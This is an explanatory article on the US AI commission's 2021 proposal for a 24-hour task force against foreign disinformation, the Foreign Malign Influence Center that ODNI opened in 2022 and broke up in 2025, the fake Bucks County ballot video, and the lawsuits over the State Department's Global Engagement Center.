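# The US AI commission's 2021 proposal for a joint task force against foreign disinformation

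## What the commission proposed in 2021

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission, urged the US government to create a Joint Interagency Task Force against foreign disinformation, with a 24-hour operations center. It made the proposal because it expected artificial intelligence to increase the scale, precision and persistence of foreign propaganda. It wanted the government to build the task force on an existing law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center*, Congress had established a center on foreign influence in December 2019, following the intelligence agencies' assessment of Russian efforts to influence the 2016 presidential election. The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence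 agencies. It opened in September 2022, and ODNI later set out plans to merge its core functions into other offices.

Congress created NSCAI in the defense act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it how the United States should advance AI for its national security and defense. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's Final Report, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, a mix of technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Members of both parties nominated commissioners. According to NSCAI's list, Democratic congressman Adam Smith nominated Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Republican congressman Greg Walden nominated Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services.

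The commission could only make recommendations, and it sent proposals to Congress and the White House during its work before finishing with a 16-chapter Final Report. The chapters contain the main recommendations, and separate Blueprints for Action set out steps for individual departments. The commission submitted the report on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

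### The threat as the commission saw it

The first chapter covers five threats, starting with information operations. The others are the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and biotechnology. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the published summary of that chapter, divides the problem of information operations into message, audience and medium.

The message is the content. AI can write original text and fake images, audio and video that people will find very difficult to tell from the real thing. The audience is whoever the adversary wants to reach. AI can profile individuals' preferences, beliefs and behavior, which helps an adversary choose targets and tailor messages to them. The medium is the platform. The algorithms that rank posts in a social media user's feed are also a form of AI, and they can carry malign information (NSCAI's loose term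 for what an adversary spreads) to a far larger public.

NSCAI contrasted the 20th-century practice of sending "one powerful message to 1 million people" with campaigns that also send "a million individualized messages", each based on what the sender knows about the target's digital life, emotional state and social network.

Any defense has to account for this difference. Anyone can record and rebut a public broadcast, but a message that only one person receives leaves no common text to rebut, and outside analysts will see fragments at best. Apart from the people running such a campaign, employees of the platform that carries it are best placed to see all of it.

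The commission acknowledged that adversaries "do not need AI" to bombard Americans with malign information, but wrote that AI was starting to change such attacks "in kind and in degree". Its evidence for the change was thin, and the million individualized messages were still mostly a forecast in early 2021. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), a January version of the document, offered a few cases. Taiwanese officials said that China's government had tested its AI-powered capacities during Taiwan's 2020 elections. Social media accounts harassed the general manager of a National Basketball Association team after he sided with the Hong Kong protests, and the commission thought that autonomous bots might have taken part. Other campaigns used AI-generated fake personas. But the Taiwanese claim came from the target of the alleged campaign, the commission was unsure that bots were involved in the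 basketball case, and a fake persona is very different from a message composed around one reader's emotional state.

### The October 2020 dispute

The commission considered another institution before it proposed the task force. NSCAI issued recommendations quarterly during 2020, and its third-quarter set contained 80 draft recommendations under six headings. ExecutiveGov's *AI National Security Commission Presents 80 Recommendations in Interim Report* lists one of the headings as defending and competing against malign information operations that use AI. Under that heading, the staff proposed a Malign Information Detection and Analysis Center (MIDAC). Breaking Defense (2020) described it as a government-controlled body with an elite team of intelligence analysts who would "trace and attribute" what US adversaries produced. Attributing a campaign means establishing who is behind it with enough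 confidence to act or to say so publicly. The staff presented the center as part of an "offensive approach".

The commissioners discussed foreign disinformation at the end of a public online meeting on October 8, 2020, which was scheduled for two and a half hours (Federal Register, 2020). Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020) reported that they disagreed. Schmidt backed everything the staff recommended but thought it was "probably still not enough", because deepfakes and fake text would only get worse. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, called the problem one of the key issues of our time and suggested that AI might be expanding the scope of psychological operations.

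Andrew Moore, the head of cloud AI at Google, was not sure the commission should assume it knew how to attack the problem. He said the next bad things would not be "things that we could prepare for". Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition, said that nobody had clearly defined malign AI and that managing the threat would first require mapping its characteristics.

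Neither Moore nor McFarland denied the danger. Nextgov found broad agreement that AI tools could become serious threats in the wrong hands and that the problem would probably grow. Moore's doubt was about foresight, since a center designed around current techniques may miss the next ones. McFarland's was about daily work, since analysts without a definition have no rule for what to collect or when to stop.

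The commission postponed the topic until its final report. Defense Daily counted 14 postponed recommendations, nine of them on malign information, which is consistent with the 66 recommendations published in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The co-chairs' letter in that document still lists defending democracies from AI-enabled disinformation first among its key ideas, though the document has no chapter on the subject. Breaking Defense added a clarification to its story that the commissioners had not approved the MIDAC.

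### The task force

The commission included the Joint Interagency Task Force in its January 2021 draft and kept it in the March report. The draft's description of the task force is somewhat longer than the one in the published chapter summary.

Congress had authorized a Foreign Malign Influence Response Center within ODNI, but the center had not yet opened. NSCAI wrote that the government "should use this authority" to create a "technologically advanced, 24-hour task ...".

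The round-the-clock schedule follows from the commission's view that responses had to be fast. NSCAI's *Final Report* argued in its executive summary that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled disinformation attacks without AI-enabled machines of their own. In the January draft, the center would "act in real time" against foreign campaigns. An office that writes assessments can work to a publication schedule, but an operations center needs people on duty at all hours to notice something like a forged video and call whoever can respond.

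The task force would "lead and integrate government efforts to counter foreign-sourced malign information" and also work with private companies. NSCAI acknowledged that companies had taken the leading role so far and that social media firms already had extensive operations to track and manage content on their platforms. But it called the link between government and companies "ad hoc" and asked for "a more integrated public-private response". Under the January draft, the center would survey the relevant public and private actors and coordinate among them. Neither text proposes that the task force order companies to remove content.

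The draft covers tools and staff only briefly. NSCAI wrote that the center must have modern AI-enabled digital tools and staff with specialized expertise to "expose, attribute, and respond effectively".

The practical meaning of "counter" is less clear. It could cover a public warning, a tip to a platform, a criminal charge, sanctions or a cyber operation, and each of these belongs to a different part of the government or to no part of it. The commission was more explicit about the Joint Cyber Planning and Operations Center, which it backed in the same chapter. It wanted this center, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, to have "multi-agency jurisdiction" and the authority to investigate threats, support defensive measures and coordinate responses. The chapter summary gives no similar list of powers for the disinformation task force, only its mission and a reference to the 2019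 law.

### Detection and provenance

The commission also made two recommendations about technology alongside its task force proposal. A center has little to coordinate if it cannot tell a real recording from a fake, or one sender from another.

One proposal was to give more money to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. DARPA already ran two programs to detect synthetic media, Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics. The commission wanted DARPA to also develop tools for attributing and disrupting whole disinformation campaigns, then help move those tools into the departments that would use them. In January, the commission had instead favored a fund, created by Congress, that would attract companies and investors through a Grand Challenge. This would build on a Deepfake Detection Challenge that private companies had already launched.

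In the January draft, NSCAI also warned more bluntly that detection technologies "may ultimately fail", citing research which suggested that AI detectors would not be able to authenticate reality. One technical reason to take this seriously is that a generative adversarial network, one of the methods the commission named for making deepfakes, trains a program that produces fakes against a second program that tries to spot them. A better detector can therefore be used to train a program that produces more convincing fakes.

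NSCAI also asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead a second, separate task force to study standards and technologies for certifying the provenance of content. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how people changed it along the way. Instead of searching for signs of forgery, a provenance system checks the media's origin. A publisher secures a video with cryptography and may embed a "fragile" watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if someone tampers with the file. The system also tracks expected changes, such as those made in production and transmission, so that ordinary handling is not flagged as tampering. The recommendation appears in the March text but is not among the January draft's proposals on information operations.

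NSCAI called provenance "more technologically robust" than detection as a way to prevent "the impersonation of trusted sources of information". This benefit is real but narrow. A valid record can show that a broadcaster published a given clip, but it does not address a false claim in plain text from an account that never pretended to be a broadcaster. It also does not change how audiences are targeted or how posts are ranked.

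### What the 2019 law provided

NSCAI relied on the authority of section 5322 of the defense act for fiscal year 2020, now section 3059 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. That section, *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, differs from the commission in how it defines the problem. It defines foreign malign influence as "any hostile effort" to influence, overtly or covertly, public opinion in the United States or the policies or activities of its federal, state or local governments, including elections. The effort must be made by the government of a covered foreign country, or at its direction, on its behalf or with its substantial support. The covered countries are Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, plus any other that the center's director adds.

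The definition does not require the information to be false or the campaign to use AI. It covers a hostile government that leaks genuine documents to swing an American election. It excludes a terrorist group without state backing, though NSCAI's threat model included non-state adversaries. It also excludes a Chinese campaign aimed only at Taiwanese voters, which was one of the commission's own examples.

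The definition partly answers McFarland's complaint because it gives analysts a rule. But the rule depends on sponsor and purpose, and both take investigation to establish. An analyst cannot know that a suspicious post is foreign malign influence until someone has worked out who is behind it, which makes it hard for the center to act in real time, as it is supposed to.

The functions differ as well.

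| | NSCAI's task force | The center in the U.S. Code |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead and integrate government efforts against foreign-sourced malign information | Serve as the primary organization for analyzing and integrating the government's intelligence on foreign malign influence |
| Staff | Specialists with AI-enabled tools | Analysts from all elements of the intelligence community, including those with diplomatic and law enforcement functions |
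| Information | A survey of relevant public and private actors | Access to all intelligence and other reporting that the government has on the subject |
| Tempo | 24-hour operation, action in real time | Assessments, indications and warnings, and a report to Congress at least once a year |
| Response | Expose, attribute and counter campaigns | Recommend possible responses when the President or the Director of National Intelligence asks |
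| Companies | Coordinate with them | No stated function |

NSCAI wanted a body that would integrate agencies' activities, while the one Congress had already authorized was meant to integrate their information. The House report on the measure, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called for "robust, independent, and vigorous analysis" of data on foreign threat networks, and the functions in the law match that aim.

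This is a serious shortfall for a body meant to lead. The Director of National Intelligence appoints the center's director, who reports to that office and has no power over any other agency. If the center's analysts learned that a foreign service was circulating a forged recording of an election official, they could warn policymakers and Congress but could not direct the FBI to open a case or the State Department to lodge a protest. They have a duty to propose a response only when the President or the Director of National Intelligence requests one. Congress had provided separately for the platforms, which would hold much of the evidence. The same defense act called for a Social Media Data and Threat Analysis Center, as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted. The MIDAC that the commissioners set aside in October, whose analysts would have traced and attributed disinformation, would have fitted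 the 2019 law better than the task force that followed it.

The proposal could still have worked. A center with access to everything the government knows, and with analysts from diplomatic and law enforcement agencies, could gain considerable informal influence, because agencies tend to listen to whoever has the most complete information. A president could also order departments to work through it, but its power to lead would then last only as long as presidents kept that order in place. A more durable mandate would have required Congress to amend the section. When Congress amended it in December 2022, it added conditions for closing the center, left the functions unchanged, and removed "Response" from the name.

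## What was built: the Foreign Malign Influence Center

The government carried out only a small part of NSCAI's proposal. On September 23, 2022, ODNI opened the center that Congress had authorized in 2019, now called the Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC). Its staff analyzed intelligence on foreign influence and helped warn the public about it, most visibly during elections. No administration set up a Joint Interagency Task Force with a 24-hour operations center, and in August 2025 ODNI began to break up the smaller FMIC.

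Little evidence suggests that the commission caused the center to open. ODNI's history of the center credits Congress and the Director of National Intelligence and does not mention NSCAI. Congress had passed the law more than a year before the Final Report, so the commission could at most have added to the pressure on ODNI to act on it.

The same history gives no reason for the 33-month delay. Waiting was easier because the section of the U.S. Code that establishes the center sets no deadline for opening it, and because ODNI already had an election threats executive, who coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on election security. That post dated from 2019, and ODNI moved it into the center when it opened.

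### A small office within ODNI

The center's director was the Director of National Intelligence's principal adviser on foreign malign influence. ODNI divided the staff into three groups: mission management, partner engagement and analytic integration. ODNI's description of the center gave no headcount, but its *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 reorganization offers a clue to the center's size. ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year by "refocusing" the center, about 1 percent of the more than $700 million a year it expected to save from the whole reorganization.

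ODNI gave the center a broader working definition of foreign malign influence than the one Congress had written into law. It covered attempts by governments, non-state groups or proxies to sway opinion or behavior in any other country by hidden, subversive, coercive or criminal means. Unlike the statute, it therefore included terrorist groups without state backing and campaigns aimed only at foreign voters.

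Much of the center's work was internal to the intelligence agencies. Its staff looked for gaps in what the agencies were collecting, managed collection and analysis to fill them, and combined the results into warnings about adversaries' capabilities, intentions and operations. The executive oversaw an "Experts Group" that analyzed intelligence on foreign interference in elections. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* describes the executive's job as convening an interagency group to evaluate and publicize evidence of such interference.

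Besides establishing what was true, officials had to decide whom to tell. A public warning can draw attention to a falsehood that few people have seen, while silence leaves its targets unprepared. A former official told Nextgov/FCW for *Inside America's next information war* that intelligence analysts also have to weigh the damage suspected propaganda might do against Americans' freedom to read it and make up their own minds. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, an article critical of the later cuts, reports that the government had a written framework for notifying those affected and the public, and that the FMIC published the process before the 2024 election.

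The center also posted regular public updates during that campaign on the methods China, Iran and Russia were using and what each country apparently wanted, including which candidate it preferred. Just Security notes that the center took care to explain that Iran was trying to undermine Donald Trump's candidacy, which counts against the idea that the center reported only on foreign help for Trump.

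In September 2024 ODNI officials told reporters that AI was helping Russia and Iran tailor content more quickly and convincingly, and that Russia had produced the most AI content about the election. But they considered AI an accelerant of foreign influence and not yet a revolutionary tool. NSCAI had expected AI to change foreign influence in kind as well as degree, but three years later the intelligence agencies were reporting mostly a change in degree. The Record reported that some of the government's public alerts that year concerned deepfake videos with false claims about Vice President Kamala Harris.

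### How it compared with the design

The center fell well short of the commission's design. ODNI's description of it mentions no operations center, round-the-clock staff or AI tools, although the center's analysts may have used other agencies' AI tools. The center led only on intelligence, while other departments kept control of prosecutions, sanctions and diplomatic protests.

The center came closest to the commission's proposal on links with companies, since ODNI listed partnerships with the private sector among its tasks. Two other agencies also dealt with the platforms. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force worked to identify and disrupt covert campaigns by foreign governments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, trained state and local election officials and helped them protect their systems. According to Nextgov/FCW,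 the FBI and CISA had worked with platforms to have false content taken down, but largely pulled back from about mid-2023, partly because of conservative lawsuits alleging that these contacts were censorship. The commission had complained in 2021 that the link between government and companies was ad hoc, and by the 2024 election that link was probably weaker.

NSCAI had wanted one body to lead the work against foreign disinformation. In practice, the FMIC assessed foreign campaigns, the FBI investigated them, and CISA had the contacts with local election offices. The three informed the public through joint statements.

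### The Bucks County video

One of those statements concerned a fake video from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. On the afternoon of October 24, 2024, a conservative account on X posted footage of someone opening mail-in ballots and tearing up one marked for Trump, according to the local news report *Video showing destruction of Bucks County ballot is fake* (2024). Users shared the video tens of thousands of times within hours.

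Residents complained to the authorities about the video, and the district attorney, Jennifer Schorn, received many calls about it, including one from the police chief of Yardley Borough. County election officials and law enforcement debunked the video within three hours, according to an Associated Press story published by WHYY, *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024).

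The county knew its own ballots, and its election board announced that the envelope and other materials were not authentic. The Associated Press listed several giveaways: the envelopes were glossy instead of matte, the green was the wrong shade, and no voter had written a return address. Pennsylvania officials are also not allowed to start processing mail ballots until 7 a.m. on Election Day. The county's Republican committee also called the video disinformation, which probably mattered to the voters the video was meant to alarm. Saucon Source's *Bucks Co. Board of Elections Debunks ‘Fake’ Ballot Video* reported that the election board notified the FBI and state authorities.

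Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, was the first to blame Russia publicly. Apparently within hours of the video's appearance, he wrote on X that it was fake and that the Russians had made it. (CyberScoop dates this post to Wednesday, which cannot be right if the video first appeared on Thursday.) Linvill could move quickly because his team had been tracking the network responsible, Storm-1516, since 2023. The video matched the network's style, and the X user who popularized it had been early to spread several of the network's previous stories.

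On Friday, CNN reported that US investigators suspected Russian operatives, and ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued a statement that night, according to Rogue Valley Times' *US says Russians made fake video of ballots being destroyed* (2024). The agencies attributed the video to Russian actors, based on available information and earlier Russian videos, and added that local officials had already debunked its content (ODNI, 2024). The statement does not name the FMIC, but an Associated Press story in Newsday later reported that the center was involved in the effort.

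The rebuttal took up to three hours and the official attribution a little over a day. That is fast for three agencies that must agree on who was responsible, and their finding had an authority that a professor's post lacked. A 24-hour federal center might have sped up the attribution. It would have helped less with the rebuttal, which depended on residents who saw the video and officials who knew what their envelopes looked like. Schorn's office was planning its own version of the commission's idea, with two attorneys available "24/7" on Election Day to screen fraud allegations.

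The video may not have involved AI. Just Security calls it a deepfake, but the Associated Press describes a staged scene with an actor. If that report is right, the network could make a convincing enough fake with a camera and some printed envelopes, and software that looks for signs of AI generation would have found none.

A week later the same three agencies attributed a second video to Russian influence actors. In it, people who claimed to be from Haiti appeared to have voted illegally in several Georgia counties.

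### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration cut back all three bodies in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force disbanded in a February 5 memorandum, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of "weaponization". CISA lost roughly 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce. The Record reported that it also reduced its election security training and digital security help for state and local officials.

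The loss at CISA affects the other agencies' work. Bucks County heard about the video from its own residents, but a county would need a federal contact to learn of a hoax that US intelligence had discovered in advance. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked in 2026 how intelligence officials would warn local election officials now that CISA was so much smaller.

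Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced the changes to the FMIC on August 20, 2025, as part of a reorganization called ODNI 2.0. In its fact sheet, ODNI made three main arguments: that the center was redundant, that the previous administration had used the center and its predecessors to justify censorship, and that ODNI had developed a "hyper-focus" on elections since 2017.

ODNI argued that the center was redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, and of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign influence on Americans. In Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab replied that this overlap was the reason to have a center: "It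 wasn't redundant, it was supposed to solve for redundancy." The statute supports Brooking's account of the center's purpose, since Congress made it the primary organization for integrating this intelligence. Another office could do the same job, but only if someone has clear responsibility for it.

ODNI's main example of censorship was from October 2020. It wrote that the election threats executive had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, shortly before Twitter removed the story. Trump was president then, and the FMIC did not open until almost two years later, so the example is little evidence of what the center did under Biden. According to Just Security, the center never recommended censoring any source. The censorship charge was part of a much larger dispute, in which the State Department's Global Engagement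 Center was a more prominent target.

The complaint about elections is partly accurate, because the center's best-known work concerned them. But this was not necessarily a fault, since the statute expressly covers elections.

### Shut down or scaled back

News organizations have described the result differently. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Gabbard "eliminated" the center. ABC News wrote that the plan involved "dissolving" it (6abc, *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*), and The Record used "scaled back". ODNI itself described the change as refocusing the center's functions and integrating the core ones into other offices.

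ODNI dismantled the center as a working unit but did not legally terminate it. Brooking's description, that Gabbard had terminated the center "in all but name", is therefore more accurate than "eliminated" or "scaled back". By October 2025 the center's functions had moved to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the National Intelligence Council, according to Nextgov/FCW. The jobs that ODNI cut in the reorganization were to end on September 23, 2025, three years to the day after the FMIC opened.

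In December 2022, three months after the center opened, Congress passed an amendment under which the Director of National Intelligence may terminate the center only after December 31, 2028. The Director must first send the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees a determination that termination is appropriate. It must describe in detail how other offices can and will perform the center's functions, and how and when the Director's office will wind the center down. Without that determination, the center continues. The law sets no expiry date, although some press reports described the center as due to expire at the end of 2028.

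ODNI could cite a neighboring section of the code, which lets the Director terminate national intelligence centers created under that section. ODNI has cited the same section as part of the FMIC's legal basis. That argument looks weak, because the 2022 amendment is newer and deals with this center by name. ODNI's better argument is that it has only moved the center's functions to other offices. Yet the U.S. Code also requires the center to have a director and analysts from all elements of the intelligence community, and spreading their work among other offices is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The section on the center provides no penalty if ODNI fails to comply.

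In July 2025, a month before Gabbard's announcement, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required a plan, due within 90 days of enactment, for terminating the center and set a timetable for closing it, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The vote was 15 to 2, with Warner in favor of the bill, which covered many other subjects. In January 2026, he and Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House committee, objected to the center's "dismantling".

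The provision did not survive negotiations. Division F of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), enacted as Public Law 119-60, ended two other parts of ODNI, the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the Office of Engagement, but left the FMIC in law. Gabbard had cut the FMIC and the counterproliferation center in the same announcement.

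The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would repeal a series of ODNI positions and councils, but not the FMIC. The committee approved the bill in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also revived part of the public-private link that NSCAI had asked for, this time with AI developers. It directs the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI's counterintelligence division to exchange threat information with AI companies and researchers, whose participation would be voluntary. One reason it gives is that foreign adversaries have used American AI to generate synthetic media for influence campaigns.

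### What remained in 2026

An ODNI official told Nextgov/FCW in 2025 that the FMIC had replaced the post of election threats executive under the Biden administration, although ODNI's own description of the center had the executive working inside it. The post returned in May 2026, shared by Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). The two officials told congressional aides that ODNI would keep following the existing notification framework. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, named its own election lead to support ODNI's effort.

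ODNI maintained that its core functions were unaffected and that its election briefings were on par with those of earlier election years. But it was reporting less to the public and Congress. The March 2026 annual threat assessment was the first in nearly a decade that did not describe foreign threats to US elections. In a July letter, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that ODNI had missed a May 7 legal deadline for a report on foreign threats to the midterms and had given the committee only one staff-level briefing on the subject. They also complained that it had not published a declassified version of its assessment of foreign threats to the 2024 election.

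The letter came from the opposition party, but its claim of a missed deadline is easy to check. The claim is also relevant to the test Congress wrote in 2022. To terminate the center after 2028, a Director will have to show that other offices can and will perform its functions. The work of those offices since the reorganization will be the obvious evidence.

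## The Global Engagement Center and the charge of censorship

ODNI accused the FMIC and its predecessors of serving censorship, but the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC) faced the more developed version of that charge. The GEC led the government's work against foreign propaganda from 2016 to 2024 and is the closest precedent for the commission's task force. Two conservative news outlets and the state of Texas sued over its dealings with companies that rate news sites. Their suit is central to the argument that the government should not run such a body.

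### A mandate to lead

President Barack Obama created the center in March 2016 to counter terrorists. The White House's *Executive Order 13721* (2016) directed it to coordinate what government agencies told "foreign audiences abroad" about the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other violent extremists. Other agencies had to lend the center staff and share intelligence on request, but only as far as their budgets and missions allowed. Senior officials from ten agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, sat on a steering committee that advised the secretary of state.

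Nine months later Congress widened the center's mission. Section 1287 of the defense act for fiscal year 2017 required the secretary of state essentially to reestablish the center with a different purpose, structure and authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Engagement Center*. The new center was to "lead, synchronize, and coordinate" federal efforts to expose and counter propaganda and disinformation from foreign governments and other foreign groups aimed at undermining US national security. Congress also required the center to close eight years after the act became law.

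Obama's order had defined the center's work as reaching foreign audiences, while the defense act defined its mission as countering propaganda from foreign sources. The act's definition therefore covered a Russian story written for readers in Ohio, which the order's did not. The GEC still worked mainly overseas, but its strategy, updated in 2021, also mentioned propaganda threats to the United States.

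This mandate was much closer than the FMIC's to the commission's design, because it covered what agencies did as well as what they knew. The GEC differed from the proposed task force mainly in its audience and its place in government. NSCAI worried above all about campaigns against Americans and wanted to build on ODNI's authority, whereas the GEC belonged to the State Department and its head reported to the secretary through the under secretary for public diplomacy. The GEC could give grants but had no evident power over American companies.

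### What the inspectors found

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) is the fullest public account of the center's performance. The inspectors reported 167 staff, 117 of them contractors, and a budget of $74.26 million for fiscal year 2020. The center had divisions for Russia, China, Iran and counterterrorism, and spent $16.2 million that year on analytics, research and technology.

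The inspectors singled out one publication for praise, an August 2020 report called *The Pillars of Russia's Disinformation and Propaganda Ecosystem*. The report described Russian tactics and named sources of Russian disinformation, and the inspectors credited it with helping foreign governments, academics, journalists and civil society groups to resist them. The GEC's least controversial way of working was to publish what it had learned under the government's own name and let readers decide what to do about it.

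The inspectors were less impressed with how the center ran. It had a clear legal mandate, they wrote, but an inherited structure, weak control over contractors and limited planning kept it from fully meeting its mission. For nearly half its existence it had no presidentially appointed head. Its staff filed 26 discrimination or harassment complaints between February 2020 and October 2021, a high number for a small office. It had also not carried out risk assessments for its analytics platforms or obtained authorization to operate them. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the inspection showed the center still lacked the authority to do its job. An office can have a clear mandate and still lack authority, since Congress can tell it to lead other agencies without giving it the power to direct them.

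The inspectors made 18 recommendations, and the center accepted them all. The inspectors also praised its Tech Challenges, regional competitions that funded new technology against disinformation. Fifteen months later, an award from one of them was part of a federal lawsuit.

### The case against the center

The Daily Wire, The Federalist and Texas sued the State Department and the GEC in December 2023. The suit concerned two organizations, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which had each rated the two outlets as unreliable. The plaintiffs argued that advertisers used such ratings, so a bad one reduced an outlet's revenue and readership.

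Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who defends much of the center's record, describes the alleged links to the government in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (2026). She writes that the Global Disinformation Index won $100,000 in the GEC's 2021 U.S.-Paris Tech Challenge. The GEC also listed NewsGuard in Disinfo Cloud, its directory of tools against disinformation, and the plaintiffs argued that GEC-funded videos and posts had promoted NewsGuard's ratings. In their view, if a government supports a company's work on foreign propaganda and advertises the company, it shares responsibility for what the company does to American publications.

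The charge of censorship rests on a serious principle. The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a newspaper for its opinions, and that protection would mean little if officials could pay a contractor to do it for them. Indirect punishment is also harder to challenge. An editor can challenge a government order in court, but may never learn that a rating caused a slow loss of advertising, or that public money helped the company that issued the rating.

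The plaintiffs later obtained internal documents that supported their charge more directly than the $100,000 award did. According to The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn’t Focus On U.S. Audiences* (2026), GEC staff told a State Department official that their platform for testing tools would not focus on US audiences, but the center then funded a trial that targeted The Blaze, a media outlet based in Texas. The Federalist is a plaintiff summarizing its own evidence, but its account is specific and concerns the center's own testing rather than a grantee's other business.

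The settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026), refers to a second example, State Department-funded training videos on media literacy that called the two outlets unreliable and recommended tools that would filter them. Both outlets were American, but the videos were on a German website, so the intended viewers were probably not American.

Even a careful office would have trouble separating foreign from domestic speech, because propagandists often pick up arguments that people in the target country are already having. For example, the inspectors listed foreign disinformation about the safety of American COVID-19 vaccines among the threats the GEC faced, and the settlement lists articles about vaccine safety among the plaintiffs' constitutionally protected speech. Software that searches for a foreign campaign's themes will also find Americans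 who reached similar views on their own.

### The defense

While Joe Biden was president, the government denied the charge, telling the court that the GEC had "never funded, promoted, nor encouraged" the use of technology that targeted the two outlets or other Americans. NewsGuard said that none of its State Department money had paid for its ratings of American publications. DiResta argues that the plaintiffs therefore had to rely on a long chain of causes, from a grant or a directory entry, through a private company's separate product, to an advertiser's decision. The plaintiffs never had to prove those links at trial.

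The stated purpose of the competitions, to find tools against foreign disinformation, also supports the defense. The disputed award was small compared with the center's assistance programs, which came to about $16.9 million in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General.

These are good answers to the claim that the GEC paid for the ratings. They are weaker on the question of promotion, which costs little and, for a company looking for customers, may be worth more than a grant. The government's denial was also probably too broad. If The Federalist describes the Blaze trial accurately, the center funded a test of technology on an American outlet. That would breach its own assurance, but it would not establish that The Blaze lost any readers or advertisers as a result.

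The claim that the GEC pressed social media companies to remove posts has the least support. The best evidence on this comes from *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), in which judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit concluded that several other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. But they found no evidence that State Department officials had flagged particular posts for censorship or done more than teach platforms about the "tools and techniques" of foreign actors.

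### Murthy v. Missouri

That appeal became the main Supreme Court case on the subject. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of officials and agencies in 2022, alleging that they had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge issued a broad injunction against several agencies, including the State Department. The appeals court narrowed the injunction and removed the State Department from it, so the GEC's conduct was no longer at issue when the case reached the Supreme Court.

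In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to throw out what remained of the injunction because no plaintiff had standing, the right to bring the claim in federal court. Each plaintiff needed to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of a government defendant's actions. Past restrictions could help prove this only if a plaintiff could connect a particular agency's pressure to a particular platform's later decision about the same topic. But platforms had often acted first. Facebook, for example, announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it.

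The justices also wrote that many of the district judge's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. But the decision did not clear the officials. The majority acknowledged that the government played a role in at least some of the platforms' choices, and its account of the evidence includes some menacing messages. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook's answers, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

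The Court also did not settle when contact becomes unlawful. Under the appeals court's two tests, officials coerce a platform if they suggest that it will be punished for refusing, and they "significantly encourage" it if they gain active, meaningful control over its decisions. The Supreme Court expressly declined to say whether these tests were right. An official who wants to warn a platform about a Russian network can be sure that threats are forbidden, but has much less guidance about repeated requests, regular meetings or advice on the platform's rules.

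The Texas case was still at an early stage. In May 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged standing and let most of the suit continue. It dismissed one claim because they had not identified a final agency action it could review. A judge at that stage asks whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so the ruling did not confirm them.

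### Closure and settlement

The GEC closed before the Texas court could decide the case. Its legal mandate expired in December 2024, eight years after the defense act, and Congress did not extend it. The Biden administration moved the center's activities to another State Department office, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), which represented the plaintiffs, accused the administration of sidestepping Congress. The accusation has some merit, although the end of the GEC's mandate did not by itself bar the State Department from studying foreign propaganda.

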